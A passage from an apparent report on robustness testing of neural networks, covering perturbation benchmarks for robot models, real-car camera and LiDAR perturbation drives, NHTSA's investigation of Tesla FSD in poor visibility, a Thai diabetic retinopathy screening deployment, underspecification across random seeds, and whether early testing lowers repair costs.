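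Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm, but that was because OpenVLA-OFT made little use of them. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

They also tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of perturbations. Success under both was consistently lower than predicted by multiplying the fractions of success that remained under each one alone, so even this estimate is too optimistic for this model.

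Retraining on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations raised the success rate with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the rate from a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Newer models have largely closed both gaps. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.1% with a moved camera and 93.0% from a different starting pose, although the model was adapted to LIBERO with only the standard demonstrations. On another benchmark, LIBERO-Pro, the same model succeeded in 32.7% of trials when the objects were in new positions.

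Perturbations can also enter the control loop after the camera. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 11 changes to a robot's hardware and setup, including a twisted camera mount, worn gripper pads and commands carried out in a slightly wrong direction. The average success rate of eight models fell from 93% to 77% at the middle severity level and to 51% at the highest. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus perturbations did better than the ordinary version when the camera moved, but not when commands went in the wrong direction (66% compared with 67%), because that fault does not change the camera's view.

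The fault in direction barely affected one model, X-VLA, which had a success rate of 97%. X-VLA outputs the position the arm should reach, whereas most of the others output how far it should move next. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the controller keep correcting the remaining distance, while errors in separate movements can add up. X-VLA was not robust in general, however, and succeeded in only 30% of trials when the camera was in a new place.

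### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

Simulators simplify both the sensors and the vehicle. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) therefore tests 41 camera and 31 LiDAR perturbations on a Volkswagen Passat that drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street. The street is 450 m long and has three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly block the lane.

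The tests covered two driving systems. In the first, a small neural network modelled on DAVE-2 and trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives steered the car from camera images. The second, Autoware Mini, detects obstacles by geometric clustering of LiDAR points and plans a path around them. Because it doesn't use a neural network to detect obstacles, its results show how a driving system reacts to damaged sensor data but are only indirect evidence about networks.

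In the first of three stages, the researchers measured each system's stability by perturbing a recording of 3,840 images and 640 LiDAR point clouds and comparing the system's output with its output on the unaltered data. In the second, they ran the perturbation software on the car's own computers to test whether it could keep up with the sensors, which meant processing each camera image within 33 milliseconds and each point cloud within 200. According to the published table, 36 camera and 20 LiDAR perturbations were fast enough.

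In the third stage, the software altered the live sensor data before they reached the driving system. This lets researchers test the effects of rain or glare on any day and repeat them at a chosen strength. But the tyres still grip a dry road, so the test leaves out the longer stopping distance that real rain would cause. The researchers started with the strongest level of each perturbation and tried weaker ones only after a failure. They made 119 such drives, roughly one per setting.

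Fifteen of the 36 camera perturbations and 16 of the 20 LiDAR perturbations caused at least one failure. For the camera system, the rank correlation between offline squared error and failure on the road was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64). For the LiDAR system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40 (interval 0.16 to 0.61). Offline tests therefore help predict which settings are dangerous, but not well enough to decide which ones to skip.

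The first correlation may be somewhat too high. Its interval is about as narrow as 180 independent settings (36 perturbations at five levels) would give, but the car drove under only about 70 of those settings. The researchers probably counted the untested weaker levels as successes. This assumption is reasonable, but it strengthens the correlation because weak perturbations also tend to have small offline errors.

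Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the five worst camera settings offline with the five worst on the road, and found none in common. The lack of overlap overstates the disagreement between the two tests. Each setting was driven about once, so its failure rate could only be 0 or 100%, and the five worst on the road had to be chosen from some three dozen camera settings that all failed. The four perturbations with the largest average offline errors (snowflakes, blended image regions, false colour and black rectangles) all caused failures on the road. For LiDAR, the two lists had two settings in common.

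### Why small offline errors can end in a crash

The table below shows individual cases, which are more informative than the lists. The offline error is the square root of the published mean squared error, averaged over the five levels and converted to degrees of steering-wheel rotation.

| Camera perturbation | Offline error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter | 18° | Collision after 96% of the route at the strongest level |
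| Glass blur | 27° | Steered too sharply and failed at the three strongest levels |
| JPEG compression | 34° | Steered too sharply and failed at the three strongest levels |
| Histogram equalisation | 46° | Completed at the strongest level, with very unsteady steering |
| Raindrops | 51° | Completed at the strongest level |

Glass blur had about half the offline error of raindrops, yet it caused three failures and raindrops caused none. Its error was still large, at 27 degrees of steering wheel angle. At a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, that turns the front wheels by nearly 2 degrees. If the error stayed constant, the car would be more than half a metre off its line within 10 m.

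It is more surprising that the car finished with raindrops. The errors may have partly cancelled out, like those of the alternating network in the earlier example. The recording also included the whole street, while the camera drives began 70 m further along. Finishing is a crude measure of success, though. With raindrops, the car was on average 1.11 m from its normal path, one of the widest deviations in any completed drive.

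An offline average also gives every frame the same weight, so one second of bad steering, which affects 30 of the 3,840 images (less than 1%), hardly changes it. That second might do no harm on a straight, empty stretch, but it can end the drive in a curve beside parked cars. The camera failures clustered in five places, three of them in the middle of the route. There the car turned too sharply, turned too little, or began to recover after a curve but still drifted into the parked cars.

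Adding strong snowflakes or blending image regions made the steering commands swing so far between consecutive frames that the researchers could not start the drive. Offline and closed-loop test results agree best in these cases because the network's output is wrong almost everywhere.

The LiDAR system's failures were usually collisions, even when it had lost few detections offline. Uniform noise preserved 94% of the original detections, but in one drive the car collided after 10% of the route. Impulse noise preserved more than 96% but caused a failure at every level. One method of thinning out the points removed about a quarter of the detections, but the car still finished the route at the strongest level.

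During the drives, the researchers saw the system stop detecting parked cars and then detect them again a few frames later. These gaps were short, since the system detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 m in the completed drives. But whenever an obstacle disappears, the planner may start to steer back into the lane, and then has to swerve when the obstacle reappears. Lambertenghi and colleagues think that repeated gaps prevented the planner from settling on a path. They did not measure the gaps directly, but in several cases the car strayed further from its normal path before a failure than in completed drives, which fits this explanation.

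How long a detection gap can safely last depends on what the vehicle has to do. Suppose the city vehicle with the pedestrian detector drives at 50 km/h and can first detect a person at 40 m. If it brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road, it needs about 14 m to stop, which leaves 1.9 seconds to detect the person and start braking. On a wet road, braking at 4 m/s², it needs 24 m, which leaves only 1.1 seconds. If the vehicle otherwise reacts quickly, a drop that hides the person for a third of a second is harmless on both roads, but one that hides the person for 1.5 seconds is dangerous on the wet road. Unlike an offline miss rate, a closed-loop test distinguishes between these cases if it also simulates the wet road.

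### Perturbations that are too slow for the road

The most detailed snow models for LiDAR calculate how flakes scatter the laser light. On the car's computers, two of them took about 22 and 36 seconds on average to alter one point cloud. In the time the slower one takes, the car travels 200 m at 20 km/h, almost half the length of the street, so the altered data would no longer match the car's surroundings.

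The researchers replaced these models with a much simpler one. The chance that a point is kept falls exponentially with distance, as contrast does in the fog formula, and the model adds some false points near the sensor to imitate reflections from snowflakes. The model runs in less than 2 milliseconds. They made similar approximations for rain and fog, and the simplified fog caused a collision at every level.

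These collisions are hard to relate to real weather because the severity setting, like the haze factor in the drone test, has no link to visibility in metres. Even the weakest fog could be outside the operating domain. Offline, the simple fog preserved 77% of the detections, compared with 88% and 95% for the two detailed fog models. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe the simple versions as more effective, but they may do more damage just because they are too strong.

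The time limit also ruled out the camera versions of fog and falling rain, which took 288 and 40 milliseconds per image. The road tests therefore did not measure how the steering network handles two of the most obvious perturbations in an outdoor operating domain. Faster code or precomputing parts of the effects might solve this, especially for rain, which exceeded the limit by only 7 milliseconds.

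### Retraining and real weather

In the last experiment, the researchers made one perturbed copy of every training image, using a random perturbation at a random strength, and trained the steering network further on the originals and copies together. They then test-drove the old and new versions in real conditions, alternating between them so that the weather was similar for both. Each version drove the whole street three times in each condition.

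In ordinary conditions, the original and retrained networks both finished all three drives. On a wet road, or with mud on the windscreen, low sun or real raindrops, the retrained network finished all 12 drives, while the original finished only one, on the wet road. This difference is too large to be explained by chance. In low sun, the original hit something on every drive, twice before it had covered 15% of the route.

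The perturbations in training were often crude, and many resembled nothing in nature, so variety may matter more than realism. As in the 2025 benchmark, though, no control network received the same amount of extra training on unaltered images. The retrained network also drove slightly closer to its normal path in ordinary conditions, which suggests that the extra training helped in general. But this alone is unlikely to have raised the number of successes from 1 to 12.

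These drives can also be used to check the simulated perturbations. The original network failed at the three strongest levels of simulated sun glare, and it also failed in real low sun. It finished the route with the strongest simulated raindrops, but with real ones it failed all three times, between 35% and 61% of the way along the full street. All three failures happened past the starting point of the shorter route used for the simulated raindrops. A closed-loop test on a real car can therefore still be falsely reassuring if the perturbation is unrealistic, just as simulated fog was a poor guide to real fog in the comparisons on image datasets.

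These results all come from one car on one street. The researchers trained the steering network on that street in autumn and tested it there in winter, so the curves were the same, though the parked cars and the light had changed. On an unfamiliar street, the retrained network might do much worse than 12 out of 12. The network is also very small by current standards. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests a driving model with 10 billion parameters under noise, darkness, glare and fog, but only on recorded drives, so it does not show whether a larger model would correct its own errors on the road.

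The street is the main limitation in testing the pedestrian detector. It has no junctions or pedestrian crossings, and the car drove at a fixed speed, so the drives did not test whether a system with a perturbed camera brakes in time for a person.

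## Failures of systems in use

The Volkswagen's steering network was tested on the street where it had been trained. After release, a system encounters roads, rooms and weather that its developer did not choose, and its users may not know its limits. Evidence of failures in use comes from crash reports, official investigations and researchers' observations of systems at work. Two well-documented examples are an investigation of Tesla cars in glare, fog and dust, and a study of eye screening in Thailand.

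### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is an optional Tesla system that uses cameras and neural networks to steer, accelerate and brake. The driver must supervise it at all times. On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into four crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

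NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because the car has wipers and headlights. The investigation is therefore relevant to the haze and low sun in the pedestrian detector's table, but much less relevant to drops on the windscreen.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or presses for a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, lists mandatory crash reports or the media as the source for seven of the crashes and Tesla as the source for two. The document that opened the new stage, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced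 Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754, including newer models, and lists six recent incidents that may be related.

In 2024, the alleged defect was that FSD did not react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, it had narrowed to the failure of one function, the degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this function after it began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone.

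In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the driver received no alert or received it too late to react. FSD seems to have lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it in each of these additional crashes, though NHTSA's wording is slightly ambiguous and could refer to all nine crashes.

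An early alert could have given the driver time to respond to the undetected vehicle. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels 42 m before braking, and then another 55 m if the car brakes at 7 m/s². To avoid a stationary obstacle, the driver needs the alert about 3.5 seconds before the car would hit it at that speed. A driver who has looked away because the car seemed to be driving safely will need an earlier alert.

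The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the work, although NHTSA does not say so. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

Tesla said that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them, and did not say the same of the other six. Nine crashes are also too few to estimate how well the update works. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a share of three in nine would run from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA has concerns about the system both as Tesla first released it and after the update. In March 2026, the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the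 update or which cars had it.

### Tesla's position and its test records

Tesla's detailed answers are not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks NHTSA to keep them secret permanently because they describe how FSD works in reduced visibility, how Tesla investigates incidents and how effective it judges FSD to be. Tesla argues that competitors could use this information to improve their own vehicles. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers a presentation on a camera improvement, including Tesla's testing and validation processes. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) concerns another response, which has no public version.

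Tesla's website states that Full Self-Driving (FSD) requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. But in April 2025, Tesla said that a new capability called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation from glare.

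Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the decision to use cameras without radar. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information, so cameras alone would be safer. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better, but said no such radar existed at the time. The nine crashes cannot show whether cameras alone are safer, because none involved a comparable car with radar.

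On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It asks for the severity of these conditions in physical terms, such as visibility range, if Tesla has those measurements. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the data Tesla used to train, validate and test two versions of its visibility failsafe, and how often each version gave correct and false alarms. Other requests cover the time between the first sign of poor visibility and the alert, and any validation in reduced visibility before or after Tesla switched to cameras alone.

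One NHTSA request concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already given the agency. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that it almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but only the title is public, and it is poor evidence of the document's contents.

Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those for test records and for material related to "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had said it needed more time to locate and compile the items.

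The public documents do not establish what Tesla tested before release. Tesla may have tested FSD in glare and dust and found no problem, it may have found a problem and judged the risk acceptable, or it may not have tested these conditions adequately. The lesson about early testing depends on which of these happened.

The investigation was apparently still open on 5 December 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) discussed it as current. That article is AI-written and a weak source, but an open case would fit the usual timetable. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. Tesla has meanwhile begun to release version 15 of FSD, which it says controls speed more naturally in bad weather (纯电星球News, 2026, *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍*). This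 might reduce the danger in fog, but it is not evidence that the car now warns its driver in time.

### The domain of a supervised car

It is hard to decide whether glare and fog were inside FSD's operating domain because the driver of a supervised car helps to set the limits of that domain. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA suggested that drivers may not have known that they were responsible for selecting the operating domain. Tesla's manual warns that fog can degrade performance, but gives no minimum visibility in metres for using FSD.

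Tesla's advertising, however, suggests that FSD was meant to work in fog. NHTSA asked the company to justify several public statements, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these posts would reasonably have kept FSD on in fog. ISO's rule for written ODDs supports the same conclusion, because an ODD that includes fog without a limit includes all fog. On balance, the conditions in the nine crashes are best treated as inside the domain. Even if Tesla considered some of them outside it, the car still needed to detect that it had reached a limit, and the alleged defect is its failure to do so.

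A top-down analysis would have listed all three conditions. Illumination and particulates are headings in ISO's scheme, and CV-HAZOP contains parameters for light sources and air transparency. Tesla had also built a system for detecting degraded vision years before the investigation, so its engineers knew that cameras can lose their view. The developer also had to make the harder decisions about how dense the dust could become, how late an alert could come and how often the system could miss the hazard.

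Offline tests could have measured much of this. A developer can run the software on recordings of cars driving into low sun or dust, and note when it detects the vehicle ahead and when it issues an alert. People can mark when the view becomes poor. Artificial glare might also help, since it caused failures on the Volkswagen that also occurred in real low sun. But finding out whether a driver will notice a yellow symbol and brake requires a test with drivers, preferably ones who are used to not having to intervene.

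The alert also has to be rare enough for drivers to take it seriously. In an invented example, the cameras are dangerously impaired in one minute in every 1,000. A detector catches 95% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 1,000 minutes, it produces on average 0.95 correct alerts and 9.99 false ones, so more than 90% of the alerts are false. Drivers may learn to ignore them. If the developer makes the detector less sensitive, it will annoy drivers less but miss more genuine cases or detect them later.

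NHTSA asked Tesla to describe any changes it made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and to say whether those changes caused more missed detections. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A less intrusive alert may be sensible if most alerts are false, but it is riskier if drivers rely on it to learn that the car's vision is impaired.

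### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A system can also fail its users by rejecting too many inputs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied such a case in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Google had developed a network that detects it in photographs of the back of the eye. Nurses in Thailand took these photographs and sent them to specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The network could give a result while the patient was still at the clinic.

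Between November 2018 and August 2019, the researchers observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in two provinces. Only two clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. In a bright room, a patient's pupils narrow, less light reaches the retina, and the photograph may come out dark or partly shadowed. Nurses had always worked with such photographs, but the new system did not grade images that failed its quality check. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%).

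The share of patients affected could have been higher than the 21% of images rejected. If each patient has one photograph per eye and rejections are independent, the chance that at least one is rejected is 1 − 0.79², or about 38%. If a patient's two photographs are always rejected together, because of the room or the patient's eyes, the chance is 21%. Retaking photographs would change both numbers, so the rejection rate per image is not enough to calculate how many patients went home without a result.

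Under the original study rules, a patient whose image the system could not grade had to see a specialist at another site. For some this meant a long journey and a lost day of work, even though their eyes might be healthy. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated when the system rejected images they believed they could read themselves. Slow internet connections added to the delays. At one clinic, the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients instead of the usual 200.

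The quality check may still have prevented wrong diagnoses. A network that graded every dark photograph would have rejected nobody, but it might have graded some damaged retinas as healthy. The observations show the drawbacks of a strict check, but not how many errors a more lenient one would have allowed. To find out, researchers would have to run the network on the rejected images and compare its grades with specialists' diagnoses.

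The developers intended the system to work in these clinics, so the clinics' lighting was part of its operating domain. A top-down analysis that followed the light from the room to the pupil, the retina and the camera should have found the problem. An offline test on every photograph the clinics took could also have estimated the rejection rate. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) had earlier tested the network on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, but they included only gradable ones. Their study could therefore measure the network's accuracy on gradable photographs, but not how many photographs from an ordinary clinic it would reject.

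No offline test would have shown the journeys, the lost wages or the queue in the waiting room. Observation also led the researchers to revise the study rules, without changing the network, so that specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel.

Later results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists who read the same images, and was about as good as they were at recognising patients without sight-threatening disease. Of all patients, 31.5% received a referral, but this figure combines suspected disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't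 by itself show how many people had to see a specialist because of a poor photograph.

### Rates, causes and missing reports

The Thai researchers could calculate a rejection rate because they knew how many images the system had received. A comparable crash rate for Tesla would require the distance that cars drove with FSD in reduced visibility, which is not public. Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles would not give this rate, because the 3.2 million include every car that has ever run FSD in the United States, even if its owner tried it once on a clear day.

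If that distance was 2 million miles, nine crashes would be 4.5 per million miles, and if it was 20 million, the rate would be 0.45. If human drivers in the same conditions have one comparable crash per million miles, FSD would be more than four times as dangerous as they are at the first rate and about twice as safe at the second. These distances and the human rate are invented. Chance adds further uncertainty, because a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 4 to 17.

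The mileage that NHTSA requested in July 2026 would help only partly, because Tesla has to give monthly totals by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility. Tesla has also posted that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, but that figure is even less useful here because it does not show how many of those miles cars drove with FSD on, let alone in fog.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. If only half of the relevant crashes were reported, the true number would be 18. In the example with 20 million miles, the rate would rise from 0.45 to 0.9 crashes per million miles, and most of FSD's apparent advantage over human drivers would disappear.

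The reporting rules leave some crashes out of the data. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that a US manufacturer has to report a crash if its driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. If a car scrapes a barrier in dust but nobody is hurt and the car can be driven away, the crash does not have to be reported. The criteria can also change within an investigation. In 2024, NHTSA asked about crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the last 30 seconds, but in 2026 it reduced this to 15 seconds, so a crash 20 seconds after the driver switched FSD off would no longer be included.

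Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's reports under these rules, nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert acknowledges that this is not necessarily a sign of danger, because Teslas probably cover more miles with driver assistance than any other make. Tesla's redactions are a greater problem for researchers. The company blacks out the description of almost every crash, the software version, and the field showing whether the road was inside the system's approved operating area. Ford, GM, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their descriptions. Without these fields, outsiders cannot count the crashes in glare or find out whether a new version reduced them.

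Lambert tries to recover some of the missing information by matching the time, place and vehicle in a report with local news about fatal crashes. This can identify individual cases, but it is biased towards those that journalists covered, so it would be a poor way to estimate how often fog contributes to minor collisions.

A crash that happens in glare may have another cause. The vehicle ahead might have stopped suddenly, or the network might have missed it in any light. Investigators can examine video and software logs, but they cannot repeat the crash without the glare. Experiments on altered frames can isolate only the effect of simulated glare. Running the car's software on the crash recording with the glare digitally reduced could help, but the editing would have to restore details that the camera may never have captured.

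Many failures cause no crash because the driver takes over. If drivers prevented 99 out of every 100 collisions that FSD would otherwise have had in poor visibility, nine crashes would correspond to about 900 dangerous failures. Crash counts therefore measure the combined performance of the network, the alert and the driver. In Thailand, some failures were missing from the system's results because patients stayed out of the study. Nurses at some clinics had discouraged them from joining because they feared the patients would make an unnecessary trip to a specialist.

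Driver takeovers are more frequent than crashes, so they could reveal a problem sooner. Tesla says that version 15 of FSD needs 25 times fewer critical interventions, but Faisal (2026) notes in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that the company has not published the underlying rate or data. An overall figure also would not show whether FSD had improved in fog.

A manufacturer could measure the effect of low sun much better with its own logs. The time, the place and the car's heading are enough to calculate whether the sun was low and in front of the car, and weather records show which days were cloudy. Engineers could then compare takeovers per mile when driving towards the sun with takeovers per mile on the same road at the same hour on cloudy days, when traffic is probably similar. Drivers may take over more readily when they are dazzled, so the rates could differ even with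 a perfect network. Engineers would therefore have to watch a sample of the recordings to find out what FSD had missed.

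## Whether testing early in development finds problems sooner

A manufacturer can compare driver takeovers in low sun only once people are driving its cars. The case for testing perturbations much earlier is that early tests reveal faults that standard tests miss, that faults are cheaper to fix when found early, and that fewer faults then reach users. There is good evidence for the first claim. The evidence on cost is mixed, and there is very little on whether users end up with fewer failures.

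### Faults that standard tests miss

A neural network starts out filled with random numbers, which training then adjusts. A program derives these numbers, and other random choices such as the order of the examples, from a starting value called a seed. Changing the seed produces a different network from the same code and data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. If these networks behave differently in other conditions, the developer cannot use the held-out score to choose between them.

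They illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. If β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious, infections at first grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D.

For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3, so both fit the first weeks of data equally well. But the model predicts that 23% of the population will have the disease at the peak with β = 0.5, and 40% with β = 0.4.

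Something similar could happen to two pedestrian detectors trained on clear summer frames. One might learn to recognise people by their outline and the other by the sharp contrast of their clothes. Both would detect everyone in the held-out summer frames, but the detector that relies on contrast might miss people in fog.

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and made 30 copies that differed only in the random choices in the final stage of training. The table gives the average accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in brackets. The altered images are from the highest severity level of ImageNet-C.

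| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets differ by about 11 percentage points on pixelated images and half a point on unaltered ones. Accuracy on unaltered images did not reliably predict accuracy under any of the corruptions, so picking the ResNet with the best held-out score would not have helped. The seed affected accuracy much less under the brightness corruption and on ObjectNet.

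The medical results are less clear-cut. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, again varying only the random start of the final stage, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on these images than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggests that the smaller sample does not explain the difference (p = 0.007). In a similar experiment with skin conditions, accuracy varied more than expected for one of four skin types (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result this extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

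Underspecification also affects recent speech recognisers. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a released model, Granite-Speech-2B, to 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings six times, each with a different random seed. The share of words that the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The version with the fewest errors on audiobooks had the most errors on Common Voice. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed on most measures of fairness between groups of speakers, while training for longer on the original recordings did not.

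A stress test can also reveal faults in a single network. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, built networks that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists do. They tested one of them on photographs that a veterans' hospital had taken for remote consultations. Its classifications were inconsistent for 24 (30%) of the 79 lesions that the hospital had photographed more than once. When the researchers rotated or flipped the photographs or changed their brightness or contrast, the classification changed for 16 of 101 lesions. Across all their test sets, such edits led to wrong classifications for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, even though the training had included edits of this kind.

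The typical edit changed the estimated probability of melanoma by only 1.4 percentage points, so many of the lesions whose classification changed were probably close to the decision threshold. Some of the repeat photographs may also have shown more detail than others. But a patient near the threshold still needs a dependable answer, and the network's confidence scores understated its uncertainty. On the hospital's photographs, they implied 90.7% accuracy, but the network was right only 77.2% of the time.

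Large general-purpose models can show similar differences despite equal scores. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered about 85% of one set of medical questions correctly. Without the accompanying images, o3's score fell by 2 percentage points and Gemini's by 10, which suggests that o3 had hardly needed the images for these questions. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All four recognised urgent cases equally well under stress, but in a test with contradictions, only GPT-5 abandoned correct judgments, doing so in 5 of 40 cases.

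Most of these tests need only a network and existing data, so a developer could run them long before release. However, the researchers all tested finished networks, so their results don't show how many faults in an early version would remain at release.

### Whether faults cost more to fix later

Many engineers believe that a fault becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. The belief goes back largely to Barry Boehm, whose 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* shows repair costs rising about a hundredfold before delivery in large projects, and much less in small ones. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every later citation led back to this book or to his related work. It also found five later sources with real project data, some of which report steep increases too, but the original data were no longer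 available to check.

They then analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their working time by the minute. The table gives the median time, in minutes, to find and fix a fault, by where it arose and when the developers removed it.

| Origin of the fault | First review | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
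| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases was statistically significant. The study's only significant increase was for faults from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix in a review of the requirements and 24 minutes in a test of individual program units.

These results rule out a typical hundredfold increase in the projects examined, but not a twofold or threefold increase for mistakes in the requirements. That exception matters here because a wrong fog limit or a forgotten perturbation is a requirements mistake. The median project had a team of six and lasted 61 days, so even a "late" fault was usually only a few weeks old. The data stop at delivery, and every project used the same management method, which emphasises early reviews. Menzies and colleagues accept that bad early decisions about a large system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to change.

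No comparable measurements seem to exist for neural networks, so the case for testing them early rests on argument. Some faults should be cheap to fix at any stage. For example, if the network misses people behind simulated raindrops, the developer may be able to retrain it on altered copies of existing frames, as the Volkswagen's developers did. This might cost about the same a month before release as a year before.

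The camera is harder to change. If early tests show that it saturates in low sun, the developer can order a different one. Once the vehicles are in production, fixing the same problem may mean replacing the camera in each one, changing its mounting and repeating the safety tests. The existing training frames would also have been recorded with the old lens, so the developer might have to record and label many of them again.

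Data collection also depends on the season. A team that notices in April that its training set contains no fog may have to wait until autumn to record any, whereas in January it could have started within days. The limits of the domain also become harder to change after release. Raising the minimum visibility from 200 m to 400 m before release means editing a document and some software. After release, it also takes a service away from passengers who rely on it, and the operator may have contracts that promise that service.

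Whether an early test is worth its cost therefore depends on the kind of fault it can find. If the test costs T, has a probability q of finding a fault that would otherwise come to light late, and the repair costs E early and L late, the test saves money on average when

q(L − E) > T.

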